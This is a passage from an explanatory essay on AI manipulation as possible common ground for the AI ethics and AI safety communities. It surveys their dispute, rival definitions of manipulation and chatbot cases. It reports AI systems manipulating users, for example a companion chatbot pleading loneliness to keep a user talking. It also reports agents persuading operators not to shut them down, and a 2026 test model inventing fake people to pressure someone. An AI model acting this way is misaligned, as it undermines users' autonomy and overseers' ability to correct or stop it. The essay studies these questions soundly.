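# AI manipulation as common ground between the AI ethics and AI safety communities

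## What divides AI ethics and AI safety, and why was manipulation proposed as common ground?

AI ethics and AI safety are overlapping communities of researchers and advocates who study how artificial intelligence (AI) affects people and try to influence how companies build it and governments regulate it. The ethics community concentrates on harms that AI causes now, such as discrimination, exploitation and a lack of accountability for automated decisions, while the safety community concentrates on severe risks from increasingly capable systems, including misuse and the loss of human control. Members of the two communities have criticised each other for years, sometimes bitterly, but people in both object to AI systems that manipulate people. Manipulation roughly means influencing people by bypassing or exploiting their judgement, though philosophers and lawmakers define it in competing ways.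 Some writers have proposed manipulation, or problems close to it, as a possible bridge issue, meaning one on which both communities could pursue the same policy, even for different reasons.

How promising manipulation is as common ground depends partly on why the communities are divided. Almost any shared concern might bring them together if they merely misunderstand each other. But if they disagree about what AI is and who is responsible for it, their shared use of the word "manipulation" could hide that disagreement until someone has to draft a law.

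### Where the two communities come from

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces AI safety to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about machines more intelligent than humans as a threat to human survival. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) turned this worry into engineering problems. These included reward hacking, where a system scores well on its stated objective without doing what its designers wanted, and scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems whose work people cannot easily check. Many safety researchers came to the field through effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good with limited resources. Some also hold its offshoot, longtermism, which gives great moral weight to how present actions affect distant generations.

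AI ethics has older and more scattered roots. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) trace them to the study of how algorithmic systems affect society, and say the field gained momentum once deployed products began to do visible, documented harm. In a well-known example from 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that classifies faces by gender and found that it made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Since 2018 the community has had two conferences of its own, FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency) and AIES (AI, Ethics, and Society). Safety researchers have no peer-reviewed conference of their own, as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) note in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, and they publish much of their work as preprints and blog posts. A newer body, the International Association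 for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), runs an annual conference that both communities attend.

Their different training leads the two communities to explain the same failure differently. If a hiring system ranks women below equally qualified men, a safety researcher, on Roytburg and Miller's account, will tend to say that the developers specified the wrong objective, and will look for a better one or for a way to check the system's behaviour. An ethics researcher will tend to say that the system reproduces discrimination already present in the society that built it, and will ask whose interests the objective represents and look to institutions, regulators and the people affected for the remedy.

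Many people fit both descriptions or neither. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist at the University of Connecticut, co-authored a paper on an AI-safety topic for AIES, an AI-ethics venue. It argues that AI already in use could worsen existential threats such as nuclear war. Bo and colleagues sorted the 93 researchers they surveyed into four categories (technical, sociotechnical, governance and normative) rather than into ethics and safety, so as not to leave out people whose disciplines fall outside those two labels.

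### The dispute over the pause letter

The division became widely visible in a clash that began on 22 March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from new technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The institute's page for the letter lists 31,810 signatures.

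The case for the pause took the form of four questions: whether to let machines fill society's information channels with "propaganda and untruth", whether to automate every job, whether to build nonhuman minds that might one day replace humans, and whether to risk losing control of civilisation. The call for a pause came with a longer list of demands, including a dedicated regulator, liability for harm, independent audits, and "provenance and watermarking systems", which record where media came from and mark synthetic material so that people can recognise it.

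The first work cited in the letter's first footnote was "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 FAccT paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. They call language models "parrots" because, in their view, the models string words together by statistical pattern and understand nothing. The four did not welcome the citation, and on 31 March they published a reply through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded. Fox Business quoted the reply at length in *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*.

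They began by agreeing with several of the letter's recommendations, which they had proposed in 2021, and gave provenance and watermarking as an example. Bender, writing separately on Twitter, also welcomed the signatories' question about propaganda and untruth. But Bender thought little of the questions that followed, and Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* quoted Bender's word "unhinged".

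The four authors complained that fearmongering and hype about "powerful digital minds" overshadowed the sensible recommendations. They wanted attention on the companies building the systems, which in their view exploit people, centralise power and increase social inequity. They also argued that the letter's language was itself harmful. In a passage quoted in the post *I also urge you to read this just-published message*, they wrote that talk of human-like machines deceives people into thinking a sentient being is behind the text, and lures them into trusting a chatbot's output uncritically. It also misplaces the blame: "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders." The summary accompanying DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* lists transparency, accountability and the prevention of exploitative labour practices as regulatory priorities,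 but not a pause on training.

Others criticized the letter too. Mitchell told Reuters that nobody could tell which systems would count as more powerful than GPT-4, and that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." Dori-Hacohen, whose work the institute had also cited, said that AI could make existential threats worse without reaching human-level intelligence. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that citing someone meant claiming their support for one sentence, not for the whole letter, and that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously. The institute also pointed to its published FAQ, where it acknowledged discrimination, misinformation, harm to workers and the concentration of economic power as real harms of AI systems of any capacity.

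The episode partly supports the idea of manipulation as common ground. Two hostile parties endorsed watermarking as a measure against synthetic media that passes for real. Since neither wanted to please the other, their agreement is better evidence than a joint panel would be. But the overlap was narrow. A watermark can show that a machine made an image or a text, but it doesn't help when a chatbot flatters or pressures someone who already knows they are talking to a chatbot.

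The reply also treats warnings about powerful digital minds as a source of deception, because they teach the public to believe that software has a mind. On that view, a campaign against AI systems that scheme to manipulate us would spread some of the deception it was meant to prevent.

The proposed pause also did not address the harms Mitchell and Gebru had in mind, which came from systems already on the market. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the pause did not imply a ban on using those systems.

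### How separate are the communities?

One quarrel among prominent people is weak evidence about thousands of researchers, and Roytburg and Miller set out to measure the separation between AI safety and AI ethics research. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conference venues between 2020 and 2025: four in AI and machine learning, five in language processing, and three specialised ones, including FAccT and AIES. They narrowed these to 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors, first by searching for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then by using a language model to judge relevance. They scored each paper by the share of its keyword matches that came from the safety list. By this measure, 2,874 papers matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords, and 609, a little under a tenth, matched both. To build a co-authorship network, they kept the 4,564 authors with at least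 two papers and linked any two who had written a paper together.

On this measure, 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one community. If the reported 1,233 purely safety authors and 1,003 purely ethics authors had paired up at random, only about half of their collaborations would have stayed within one community, so the preference for working within one's own community is strong.

The 83.1 per cent figure seems either to exclude authors with mixed records or to assign each of them to a side, a caveat Roytburg and Miller do not draw out. These authors make up 2,328 of the 4,564 in their study, or 51 per cent. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5 per cent of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2 per cent of ethics researchers' collaborations are internal. If only two groups exist, those rates imply about 2.8 ties inside safety and 2.1 inside ethics for every tie between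 them, so 4.9 of every 5.9 ties, or 83 per cent, are internal. The match is close enough that the 83.1 per cent figure probably describes a two-group network. Keyword matching is a loose test, since a single ethics term can turn a safety paper into a mixed one, but it is still hard to see the communities as completely separate when half of the regular authors use the vocabulary of both.

Roytburg and Miller's other main conclusion is that contact between the fields depends on a handful of brokers. In their abstract, they attribute more than 85 per cent of the connections between the fields to 5 per cent of papers, but the figure in their results table is for authors. The best-connected 5 per cent of authors lie on 88.1 per cent of the shortest co-author chains that join a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels at random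 across the same network, the top 5 per cent still lay on 86.4 per cent of such chains. A few prolific people therefore connect most of this network however its members are labelled, and the actual division between ethics and safety adds less than two percentage points to their share.

Their more informative test shows a real but moderate gap. Within five steps along the network, 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs can reach each other, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels are shuffled.

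Roytburg and Miller measured co-authorship, which does not capture whether people read one another, argue in public or lobby the same legislator. They acknowledge that they measured social and institutional separation, not a lack of intellectual exchange. They also excluded preprints, where much safety work appears, and their data omit advocacy organisations that do not publish at the conferences they studied. Their study therefore supports the claim that the two communities seldom do research together, but leaves open whether they could campaign together, which would not require joint research. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, using a different set of papers, classed 95.4 per cent as disengaged from the tensions between the two communities.

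### Is the division a mistake?

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, call the division into two camps a false binary. In the stereotype, one side cares about bias and inequality, sees the problems as social and dismisses recent AI progress as hype, while the other cares about extinction, sees the problems as technical and believes the hype. They argue that people disagree about many separate questions, such as whether AI will soon do most economically useful work, whether openly released models are dangerous, and whether the power of AI companies is undemocratic. Positions on these questions may be correlated, but many people hold combinations that fit neither stereotype. Other groups, including security professionals, regulators, open-source developers and people in the majority world, fall outside both camps.

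Their practical worry is that once people split into two hostile blocs, each bloc finds it easier to caricature the other, and fewer people can vouch for one side to the other. They urge researchers to be "surprising validators", who say publicly when they agree with the other side or disagree with their own. The Stochastic Parrots authors' grudging endorsement of watermarking would be an example.

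Bristow and colleagues acknowledge real differences between the two communities. In their account, the most basic disagreement is about how likely we are to get AI agents that nobody can control. The safety community generally thinks such agents will eventually be possible if the technology keeps developing, while the ethics community thinks the prospect is negligible or impossible for the foreseeable future. This leads to other disagreements, including how urgent the problems are, how to divide resources, and whether the other side is arguing in good faith. Bristow and colleagues also find that the communities' values differ. Safety work tends to be utilitarian and to count everyone's interests, including those of future people, whereas ethics work gives priority to those who already carry the heaviest burdens.

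So people don't seem to divide neatly into two camps, though the binary still seems to describe two clusters of belief fairly accurately. Bristow and colleagues do not mention manipulation in their list of common ground, which includes distrust of technology companies' commitment to ethics, concern about competitive pressure and weak accountability, and support for regulation.

In a July 2023 post that OODA Loop excerpted, Bender rejected the usual description for a different reason, calling talk of a "schism" between AI safety and AI ethics ahistorical. A schism requires a group that was once united, and it is hard to find one in the history above. Bender also doubts the subject matter itself. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, still holds that the term "artificial intelligence" does not refer to a coherent set of technologies, either existing or about to exist. Someone with that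 view can readily condemn a company whose chatbot misleads its users, but would find it much harder to sign a statement about AI systems that might manipulate humanity for their own ends.

Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, offers the most optimistic diagnosis. In *On the Troubled Relation Between AI Ethics and AI Safety* (2026), he argues that the perceived conflict centres on competition for a fixed pool of attention and resources, and that this perception rests mostly on misunderstandings. In the chapter's 2024 manuscript, he reasons that if total public attention to AI risk is fixed, every headline about extinction takes space from one about bias. But alarm about extinction might also draw more people to the whole subject, and enough of that interest could spill over to leave AI ethics better off.

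Whether attention to AI safety crowds out AI ethics or helps it is an empirical question, and Häggström cites two preliminary studies. Erich Grunewald found that indicators of attention and funding for AI ethics rose substantially over the rest of 2023, after existential risk drew publicity that spring. In Daniel Friedrich's experiment, people who first read about AI safety concerns showed more support for addressing AI ethics problems. Häggström concedes that neither study is conclusive. Grunewald's indicators could have risen for other reasons, such as the release of GPT-4. Still, the evidence points away from the belief that safety crowds out ethics, which critics of AI safety have often stated as a certainty.

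Häggström also observes that calls for the other side to be silent come overwhelmingly from AI ethicists, while safety researchers rarely complain about ethics work as such. A sceptic could answer that safety researchers have less reason to complain because they are better funded. Häggström admits in the essay to sympathising mostly with AI safety, and this shows in a section that speculates about the psychological reasons ethicists dismiss existential risk. Few ethicists would accept it as a description of themselves.

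Calling the divide "mostly misunderstandings" is an overstatement even on the essay's own terms. Besides the competition for resources, Häggström names another core issue, whether existential risk from AI is real, and spends several pages arguing that it is. This is a large disagreement about facts. If AI ethicists are right that the risk is a fantasy, they have good reason to want the money and attention to go elsewhere, regardless of any spillovers. Häggström does show that the two communities need not be rivals in practice. He proposes a common opponent in the "accelerationists", who think the greater danger is that caution and regulation will slow AI down.

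There is some precedent for joint statements. Gebru and researchers from Google DeepMind were among those who signed a 2023 statement on AI harms, according to VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*. When former White House adviser Alondra Nelson shared it, she cited a working group's view that present-day harms and uncertain future risks both warrant urgent attention.

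### Agreement without shared reasons

In 2021, two years before the pause letter, Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas suggested a way for the communities to cooperate without settling their disagreements. They borrowed the idea of an incompletely theorized agreement from constitutional law, where it means that people agree on a concrete policy but disagree about the reasons for it. The usual example is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, whose drafters shared no single theory of where rights come from. Stix and Maas think such agreements suit cases where the underlying disagreement looks intractable, at least for now, and a practical problem needs attention soon. They judged that AI policy met both conditions, but admitted that others might dispute the urgency.

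Stix and Maas drew their case for seeking common ground from the history of other technologies. In the early 2000s, a public quarrel between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley left the public with a caricature of nanotechnology, and Stix and Maas see it as a missed chance for the field to influence policy. By contrast, the scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s largely agreed on concrete goals and helped prepare the way for the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. These parallels are loose, and they illustrate the advantage of a united front more than they prove it.

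Stix and Maas sketched four areas where such agreements might work. Two are closely related to manipulation, while the other two, norms for publishing risky research and rules on military AI, have little to do with it.

One proposed area of common ground is the integrity of public discourse. Both communities could support measures against AI-enabled disinformation, since a society that cannot produce and share reliable information is poorly equipped to deal with present or future problems. The other is citizens' political autonomy. Stix and Maas had in mind rules that restrict tools for steering what people perceive and do, or that hold those who control such tools accountable. People worried about the present could support these rules to curb constant personalised nudging and surveillance for profit, while people worried about the far future could support the same rules to prevent "value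 lock-in", in which one generation or faction uses technology to fix its own values in place indefinitely.

They acknowledged that an agreement that skips the reasons has no clear boundary, so it may break down without warning when the technology changes and a new case arrives. They regarded it as a stopgap and warned against settling for vague principles in place of policies. Their examples also date from before ChatGPT, and in all of them a government, a political party or a company uses AI to manipulate the public. They did not discuss companion chatbots, which offer friendship, romance or emotional support, and in these two areas they did not consider an AI system that manipulates people for purposes nobody gave it.

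In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2024) connects people's misuse of AI with manipulation by AI agents themselves. Tarsney notes that people can already use language models to write personalised misinformation for millions of targets at once, or to simulate a crowd of supporters on social media. Tarsney also considers future AI agents that might talk humans into connecting them to the internet, or out of shutting them down, and concludes that near-term and long-term concerns about deception and manipulation "overlap and blend together". Häggström explains that safety researchers attach such importance to manipulation by AI agents because a hostile AI system without robots would need to manipulate people into acting for it in the physical world.

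Stix and Maas offered their areas as examples, and Tarsney called deception and manipulation "one of several areas" of overlap. They did not claim that manipulation is the best basis for joint advocacy. To support that stronger claim, manipulation would have to be a better basis than the alternatives, and the two communities would first have to agree on what went wrong, who did it, and which policy to support. An incompletely theorized agreement strictly requires only the agreement on policy. But people's views on the first two questions affect which policies they choose, so those questions are likely to decide whether the agreement lasts once a law is drafted.

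1. **Both communities see the same wrong.** When an AI ethicist objects to a chatbot that exploits a lonely user and a safety researcher objects to a model that could talk its operators out of switching it off, they object to the same kind of conduct, and both think it serious enough to campaign on.
2. **They blame compatible parties.** One community may hold the company responsible while the other fears the user or the AI system itself, provided that a policy aimed at one of these does not excuse another whom the partner community wants to hold to account.
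3. **They can back the same remedy.** There is at least one specific rule, on what models may be able to do or on how companies may design and offer them, that both would support and neither would regard as a distraction from what it cares about most.

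## What makes an AI system's influence manipulative?

The two communities can object to the same wrong only if they mean roughly the same thing by manipulation, and philosophers have not agreed on a definition. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, compares definitions to searchlights, because designers who think of manipulation as hidden influence will look for hidden features and may miss social pressure that users can see. One of Klenk's examples is a digital health assistant that looks through a user's recent purchases and tells them they should be ashamed of the meal they just ordered. The remark contains no lie or threat and its purpose is fairly obvious, so whether it is manipulative depends on the definition.

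### Rational persuasion, coercion and deception

Rational persuasion means giving people reasons that they can weigh for themselves. In *Online Manipulation* (2019), Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, who study the ethics of information technology, illustrate it with the manager of a car dealership who wants the sales team to work late. The manager can argue that customers shop later on long summer days, so late shifts bring more commission, or can offer overtime pay. Either way, the team knows what the manager wants and can refuse. Threatening to fire anyone who refuses is coercion, because it leaves the team only one acceptable option. People under coercion still understand what is happening and why they comply. If the manager has no authority to fire anyone, the threat is also deceptive, and the team decides based on a false belief.

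Manipulation often involves deception but does not require it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who doesn't want you to board a plane and tells you about real crashes that happened recently.

Klenk argues that it is too broad to define manipulation as any influence that lies between rational persuasion and coercion. Dressing up for a job interview is neither a rational argument nor a threat, but few people would call it manipulation. A usable definition has to specify what distinguishes manipulation from other influence in that range.

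### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing another person's decisions by finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in how that person decides. An influence is covert if the target is unaware of it and could not easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting the decision. The vulnerabilities include common biases, such as the urge to follow the crowd, and personal ones, such as a teenager's insecurity at a particular moment. *Online Manipulation*, by the same three researchers, adds that only the hiddenness is strictly necessary. Exploiting a vulnerability is the means of manipulation, and targeting one person's particular vulnerability makes it more effective and more worrying.

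Under this definition, a manipulator must intend the influence to stay hidden, but the target need not end up worse off. Susser and colleagues imagine that you plan to spend the evening drinking, although you agree that you shouldn't. Your friends hear of the plan and post articles about the calories in alcohol where you are likely to see them. You read the articles and decide not to drink. You agree that this is the better choice, but your friends have still manipulated you. Susser and colleagues count your loss of authorship over the decision as a real harm to autonomy, although a large enough benefit may sometimes justify it.

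An investigator testing for manipulation on this account needs evidence of what the influencer intended and what the target noticed. Evidence that the influence changed the target's decision is often unavailable, so Susser and colleagues focus on "manipulative practices", strategies that a reasonable person should expect to manipulate people.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein asks whether a government that puts graphic health warnings on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology that makes them work. Susser and colleagues think not, because people can guess roughly who put the warnings there and why, and that is enough for the influence not to be hidden. It would be hidden if the alcohol lobby had secretly paid officials to print the warnings, hoping that smokers would take up drinking.

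Susser and colleagues also discuss a case that closely resembles a chatbot pleading with a user to stay. When Uber drivers tried to log off, the app sometimes told them they were just short of an arbitrary earnings target, for instance $10 away from $330. Susser and colleagues do not consider these messages manipulative, because drivers can see the pressure and the messages are not closely targeted. They would worry if Uber secretly timed the messages to each driver's unpaid bills.

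### Careless influence

Klenk, a philosopher of technology at Delft, thinks that manipulation can happen openly. In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk borrows a case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, in which a father who thinks New York is dangerous keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she goes. She feels guilty and cancels the trip. This looks like a clear case of guilt-tripping, even though her father hides nothing.

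Susser and colleagues suspect that such cases are usually failed attempts at covert influence. In the longer article, they argue that a person who can see the pressure either cannot resist it and is coerced, or can resist it and acts on bad reasons. Neither description seems to fit the daughter. Nobody took away her options, and "bad reasons" leaves out that her father chose guilt because it works.

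Klenk's second objection is that if manipulation must be hidden, a salesperson's trick doesn't count as manipulation when the customer sees through it. Klenk thinks this puts the burden on the victim, and worries that it encourages governments to educate the public when they should be regulating the perpetrators. The objection is weaker against the idea of manipulative practices, because whether a practice is manipulative depends on what the strategy can be expected to do, not on whether one alert customer spots it.

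On Klenk's alternative, a person M acts manipulatively towards a person S if and only if two conditions hold:

1. M aims for S to do, think or feel something by means of some method.
2. M disregards whether that method reveals to S any reasons S may have for doing, thinking or feeling it.

M may well believe that S has excellent reasons. What matters is that showing S those reasons was not why M chose the method. Klenk first called this "careless" influence, but in *Rethinking Manipulation* prefers "indifference", because "careless" made readers picture a lazy manipulator, while many manipulators are cunning and plan carefully.

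On Klenk's account, then, a manipulator must have an aim but need not intend to hide anything or hurt anyone, and manipulation need not cause harm. Klenk suspects that manipulation is often permissible, for instance when parents deal with small children, but also called the manipulator's negligence "always a failing" in an interview for Rathenau Instituut's *AI and manipulation*.

The test is whether the designers would have sent the notification even if it revealed no reasons to the user. If a meditation app sends reminders purely to increase engagement, the answer is yes, and the reminders are manipulative. (Klenk's own version of this example treats "no" as the answer that indicates manipulation, which seems to be a slip, since the definition implies the opposite.) A company's internal experiments and training objectives would be good evidence of what its designers would have done, but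 outsiders rarely see them.

A drawback of this account is its breadth, and Klenk accepts that it would count a great many ordinary sales as manipulative. Klenk also suggests that machines may be unable to aim at revealing reasons, in which case they could hardly influence anyone without manipulating them. That argument predates today's chatbots, which give reasons at length. It still has some force, because a model trained to win users' approval might give reasons only because users like to receive them.

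### Four axes for influence that nobody planned

Carroll and colleagues ask how an AI system could manipulate people when no designer wanted it to. For example, if a company trains a video recommender to maximise engagement, the system may learn to draw viewers into a long series that they keep watching because they feel they have spent too much time on it to stop. The paper surveys possible definitions of manipulation without adopting one, and sorts their elements along four axes.

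The first axis is incentives. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases the reward it receives in training. Researchers can look for incentives with a causal influence diagram, a graph that links a system's decisions, facts about its environment, and its reward. If a path runs from the decisions through the user's mood or preferences to the reward, the system has an incentive to control that mood or those preferences. This does not show that the system acts on the incentive, so the second axis is intent. Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour serves some objective. They make no claim about whether the system has a mind, and they insist that designers remain responsible. Researchers could test for intent by changing how the system's actions affect people and seeing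 whether it adapts to keep its influence.

Covertness, the third axis, is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Asking people whether they are aware of it is unreliable, because the question may prompt them to say yes. The fourth axis is harm, which researchers might measure by comparing how a person fares with how they would have fared without the system. But the alternative is hard to define. For a social media feed, it could be posts in chronological order, a competitor's recommender or no platform at all.

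Each axis causes problems as a strict requirement. A system with random, untrained settings could behave manipulatively without any incentive. If a definition leaves out intent, a one-off accident during training counts as manipulation. If it requires harm, somebody has to decide which changes in people's beliefs and preferences are bad, and that soon becomes political. But if all intentional influence is manipulation, so is the work of a mathematics tutor that successfully changes what its pupils believe. Carroll and colleagues lean towards requiring covertness, arguing that people who know about an influence are persuaded if they assent and coerced if they don't. The father's guilt trip poses the same difficulty for this requirement. An earlier version of the paper, which Tarsney quotes, did propose a definition, under which a system manipulates if it acts as if it were pursuing an incentive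 to change someone intentionally and covertly.

### What people would endorse on reflection

Tarsney defines manipulation without reference to a manipulator. A statement is manipulative with respect to a choice if it tends to move the addressee's behaviour further from what they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions. People are in semi-ideal conditions if they have seen all the relevant information available to humanity, such as what is on the public internet, and have had enough time to think about a choice of that difficulty. Tarsney does not assume that they reason well or reach the truth. To "endorse" a choice is to approve of it for one's actual self. For example, someone who already has all the facts has no need to look anything up, but might still advise their less informed self to do so.

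Deception has the same structure, with beliefs in place of choices. Suppose a buyer thinks a product has a 50 per cent chance of being safe, and would settle on 70 per cent after seeing all the evidence. A statement that lowers the estimate to 40 per cent is deceptive because it moves the buyer further from 70. A statement that raises it to 95 per cent is also deceptive, because it leaves the buyer 25 points from 70 instead of 20. Choices have no such obvious scale, so Tarsney uses the buyer's ranking of the options. A statement is manipulative if it tends to make the buyer choose an option that they would, on reflection, rank below the one they would otherwise have chosen.

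Tarsney has two main reasons for leaving out mental states. Philosophers disagree about whether AI systems have beliefs and intentions, and even if they agreed, it would be hard to establish what a particular system believed or intended. We can't always use a human's intentions instead, since a political campaign's language model may send voters misleading messages that no one on the staff intended or even read. The second and more important reason is that the danger comes from a system's effects. A system that can talk its operators into connecting it to other computers is dangerous "regardless of what's going on inside its head". Tarsney thinks even the "as if" definition has most of the same problems, because a system might push people consistently in one direction without its behaviour as a whole fitting any coherent aim.

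Tarsney's standard for manipulation relies on what the people being influenced would themselves endorse. If manipulation were instead defined as leading people to act against their own good, Tarsney argues, AI systems could manipulate us whenever it was good for us. A chatbot could hide evidence of a vaccine's side effects so that people reached the justified belief that vaccines are generally safe, or exaggerate the short-term benefits of exercise to get them to the gym. That definition would also require somebody, in practice the developers or the regulators, to decide what was good for people, which Tarsney's standard avoids.

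The definition therefore requires only a choice that the person would regret on reflection, not intention or objective harm. In principle, researchers can test for such influence by comparing what people choose by default, what they choose after hearing from the system, and what they endorse once they have had the information and time to reflect. Tarsney estimates that this would take thousands of hours of human work for a single model, and calls it "not remotely realistic" at scale. Tarsney instead proposes training other AI systems to detect misleading statements and add context to them.

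Two consequences of the definition seem awkward. By this standard, a chatbot that gives an outdated opening time and sends someone to a closed shop has manipulated them. Tarsney accepts that the word will cover behaviour we would not call manipulative in a human, but a company could reasonably object that it had only made a mistake. The second consequence is more serious for companion chatbots. Semi-ideal conditions give people more information and time but leave their desires unchanged. A user who has come to depend on a chatbot over many months may sincerely endorse spending every evening with it, even though critics object to this dependence. As a partial remedy for recommender systems, Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people beforehand how much time they want to spend, and afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. This might help with companion chatbots too.

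### Three cases

A company might tune a companion chatbot to lengthen sessions. A user types that they are going to bed, the chatbot replies that it will be lonely, and the user stays for another half hour. No employee wrote that reply. The chatbot produced it because training favoured whatever kept people talking.

In a second case, adapted from one of Tarsney's examples, a chatbot on a carmaker's website tells a buyer that a car won a safety award. This is true, but the chatbot doesn't mention that a rival car won an award from a more credible organisation. In a third case, a health chatbot gushes about how responsible a user is, which pleases the user enough to book a check-up they have been putting off.

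| Account | "I'll be lonely" | True but one-sided facts | Flattery into a better decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Depends on what the user understands | Depends on whether the buyer can see the bias | Manipulative if the purpose is hidden |
| Careless influence | Manipulative | Manipulative if chosen only because they sell | Manipulative, perhaps permissibly |
| Four axes | Strong incentive; the rest needs evidence | Incentive to sell; covertness varies | Little harm, so it depends whether harm is required |
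| Semi-ideal test | Manipulative if the user would rather have slept | Manipulative if the full facts favour the rival | Not manipulative |

The lonely chatbot is a harder case for Susser and colleagues than it first appears. A user who sees the plea as a way to keep them on the app is, like the Uber driver, under open pressure. But a user who half believes that the chatbot has feelings doesn't know why those words are on the screen, much like the smoker who doesn't know about the alcohol lobby. If the chatbot has also learned to make the plea to people who seem lonely, the influence is both hidden and targeted. It is unclear whether anyone intended to hide it, since the company set a target for session length but didn't choose the chatbot's words. On Klenk's account this hardly matters, because the company wanted people to stay and didn't care whether its methods showed them a reason to.

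For Carroll and colleagues, the training objective makes the incentive clear, but establishing intent would take an experiment. Suppose engineers changed the chatbot so that talk of loneliness no longer kept people online. If it then switched to a different emotional appeal, that would be evidence of something like planning. Tarsney's test could give different results for different people, since someone who needed the sleep would regret staying, while someone who enjoyed the extra half hour might not. The remark could still deceive a user who was glad to have stayed, if it made them more likely to believe that the chatbot has feelings and they would reject that belief after reading about how such systems work.

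The four approaches differ least on the one-sided facts, because true statements can be manipulative under all of them. They differ more when a buyer knows that a carmaker's chatbot is there to sell cars. The influence is not hidden, so the buyer can discount what the chatbot says. But if the buyer still ends up with a worse car than they would have picked with all the facts, the influence is manipulative by Tarsney's standard.

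The accounts disagree most sharply about flattery, such as when a system praises a user as responsible to get them to have a check-up. For Susser and colleagues and for Klenk, this is manipulative even if the outcome is good, because the praise gives the user no reason to see a doctor. Tarsney would not call it manipulative, provided that the user would endorse the check-up on reflection, although the praise may well be deceptive about how responsible the user is. This is somewhat surprising given Tarsney's opposition to paternalism, but the standard only rules out manipulating people towards goals they would reject.

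### Which definitions do the two communities use?

Writers on technology ethics and privacy tend to start from a person or company that manipulates. Susser and colleagues developed their definition with Facebook, Uber and the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica in mind, and Klenk's test concerns designers' choices. Writers concerned with AI safety more often want a definition that covers the system itself, including behaviour that surprises its builders. In an influential definition of this kind from 2021, Zachary Kenton and colleagues, then at DeepMind, count an AI system's communication as manipulative if the human's response benefits the system and results from the system bypassing the human's rational deliberation, inducing a faulty mental state, or threatening a penalty for disobeying. Klenk reads this as an argument from safety, since a broader definition makes for a safer design,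 and notes that Kenton and colleagues themselves worried that their definition might be too broad.

The split is far from clear-cut. Carroll and colleagues use ideas from safety research, such as systems that tamper with their own reward, but they presented the paper at a conference on equity and access in algorithms. Although it deals with language models, *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines manipulation by the vulnerabilities it exploits and says that it "often operates covertly", much as Susser and colleagues might.

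Not all safety-minded writers have followed Tarsney in dropping mental states from the definition. Dung (2025), in *A Two-Step, Multidimensional Account of Deception in Language Models*, requires that a deceptive system be able to produce false beliefs in others to achieve its own goals. Berger (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, tries to generalise concepts such as belief and intention so that they apply to AI systems. Someone who worries about models that only pretend to share human values has a reason to want such concepts, because pretending involves more than having a misleading effect. An ethicist who shares Emily Bender's objection to talk of human-like machines would probably resist these concepts, and might find Tarsney's definition easier to accept because it does not use them.

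Critics from both communities can condemn the lonely chatbot on one ground or another, so these differences matter less there than in the case that worries safety researchers most. Suppose an AI agent openly asks its operators not to switch it off and gives them sincere arguments that they can examine, and the operators understand the agent's purpose. For Susser and colleagues, this is rational persuasion. For Tarsney, it is manipulation if the operators would have switched the agent off after seeing all the evidence and thinking it over. If they would still have left it running, the agent's conduct isn't manipulative under any of the definitions here, though a safety researcher might be just as alarmed.

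## Who is the manipulator: the company, the user or the AI system?

Tarsney's definition of manipulation doesn't require a manipulator, but a law does, because someone has to pay the fine, redesign the product or lose the account. If a companion chatbot tells a departing user it will be lonely, the obvious candidate is the company that sells it. If a propagandist forges documents with ChatGPT, the manipulator is the propagandist. In July 2026, a model under test created several fake people to put pressure on a real one, although nobody had told it to deceive anyone. Ethics and safety researchers tend to start from different cases, so they have different manipulators in mind.

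### The company

The four "Stochastic Parrots" researchers gave the plainest version of the first answer, the company, in their reply to the pause letter. According to DAIR's summary, the harms "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems".

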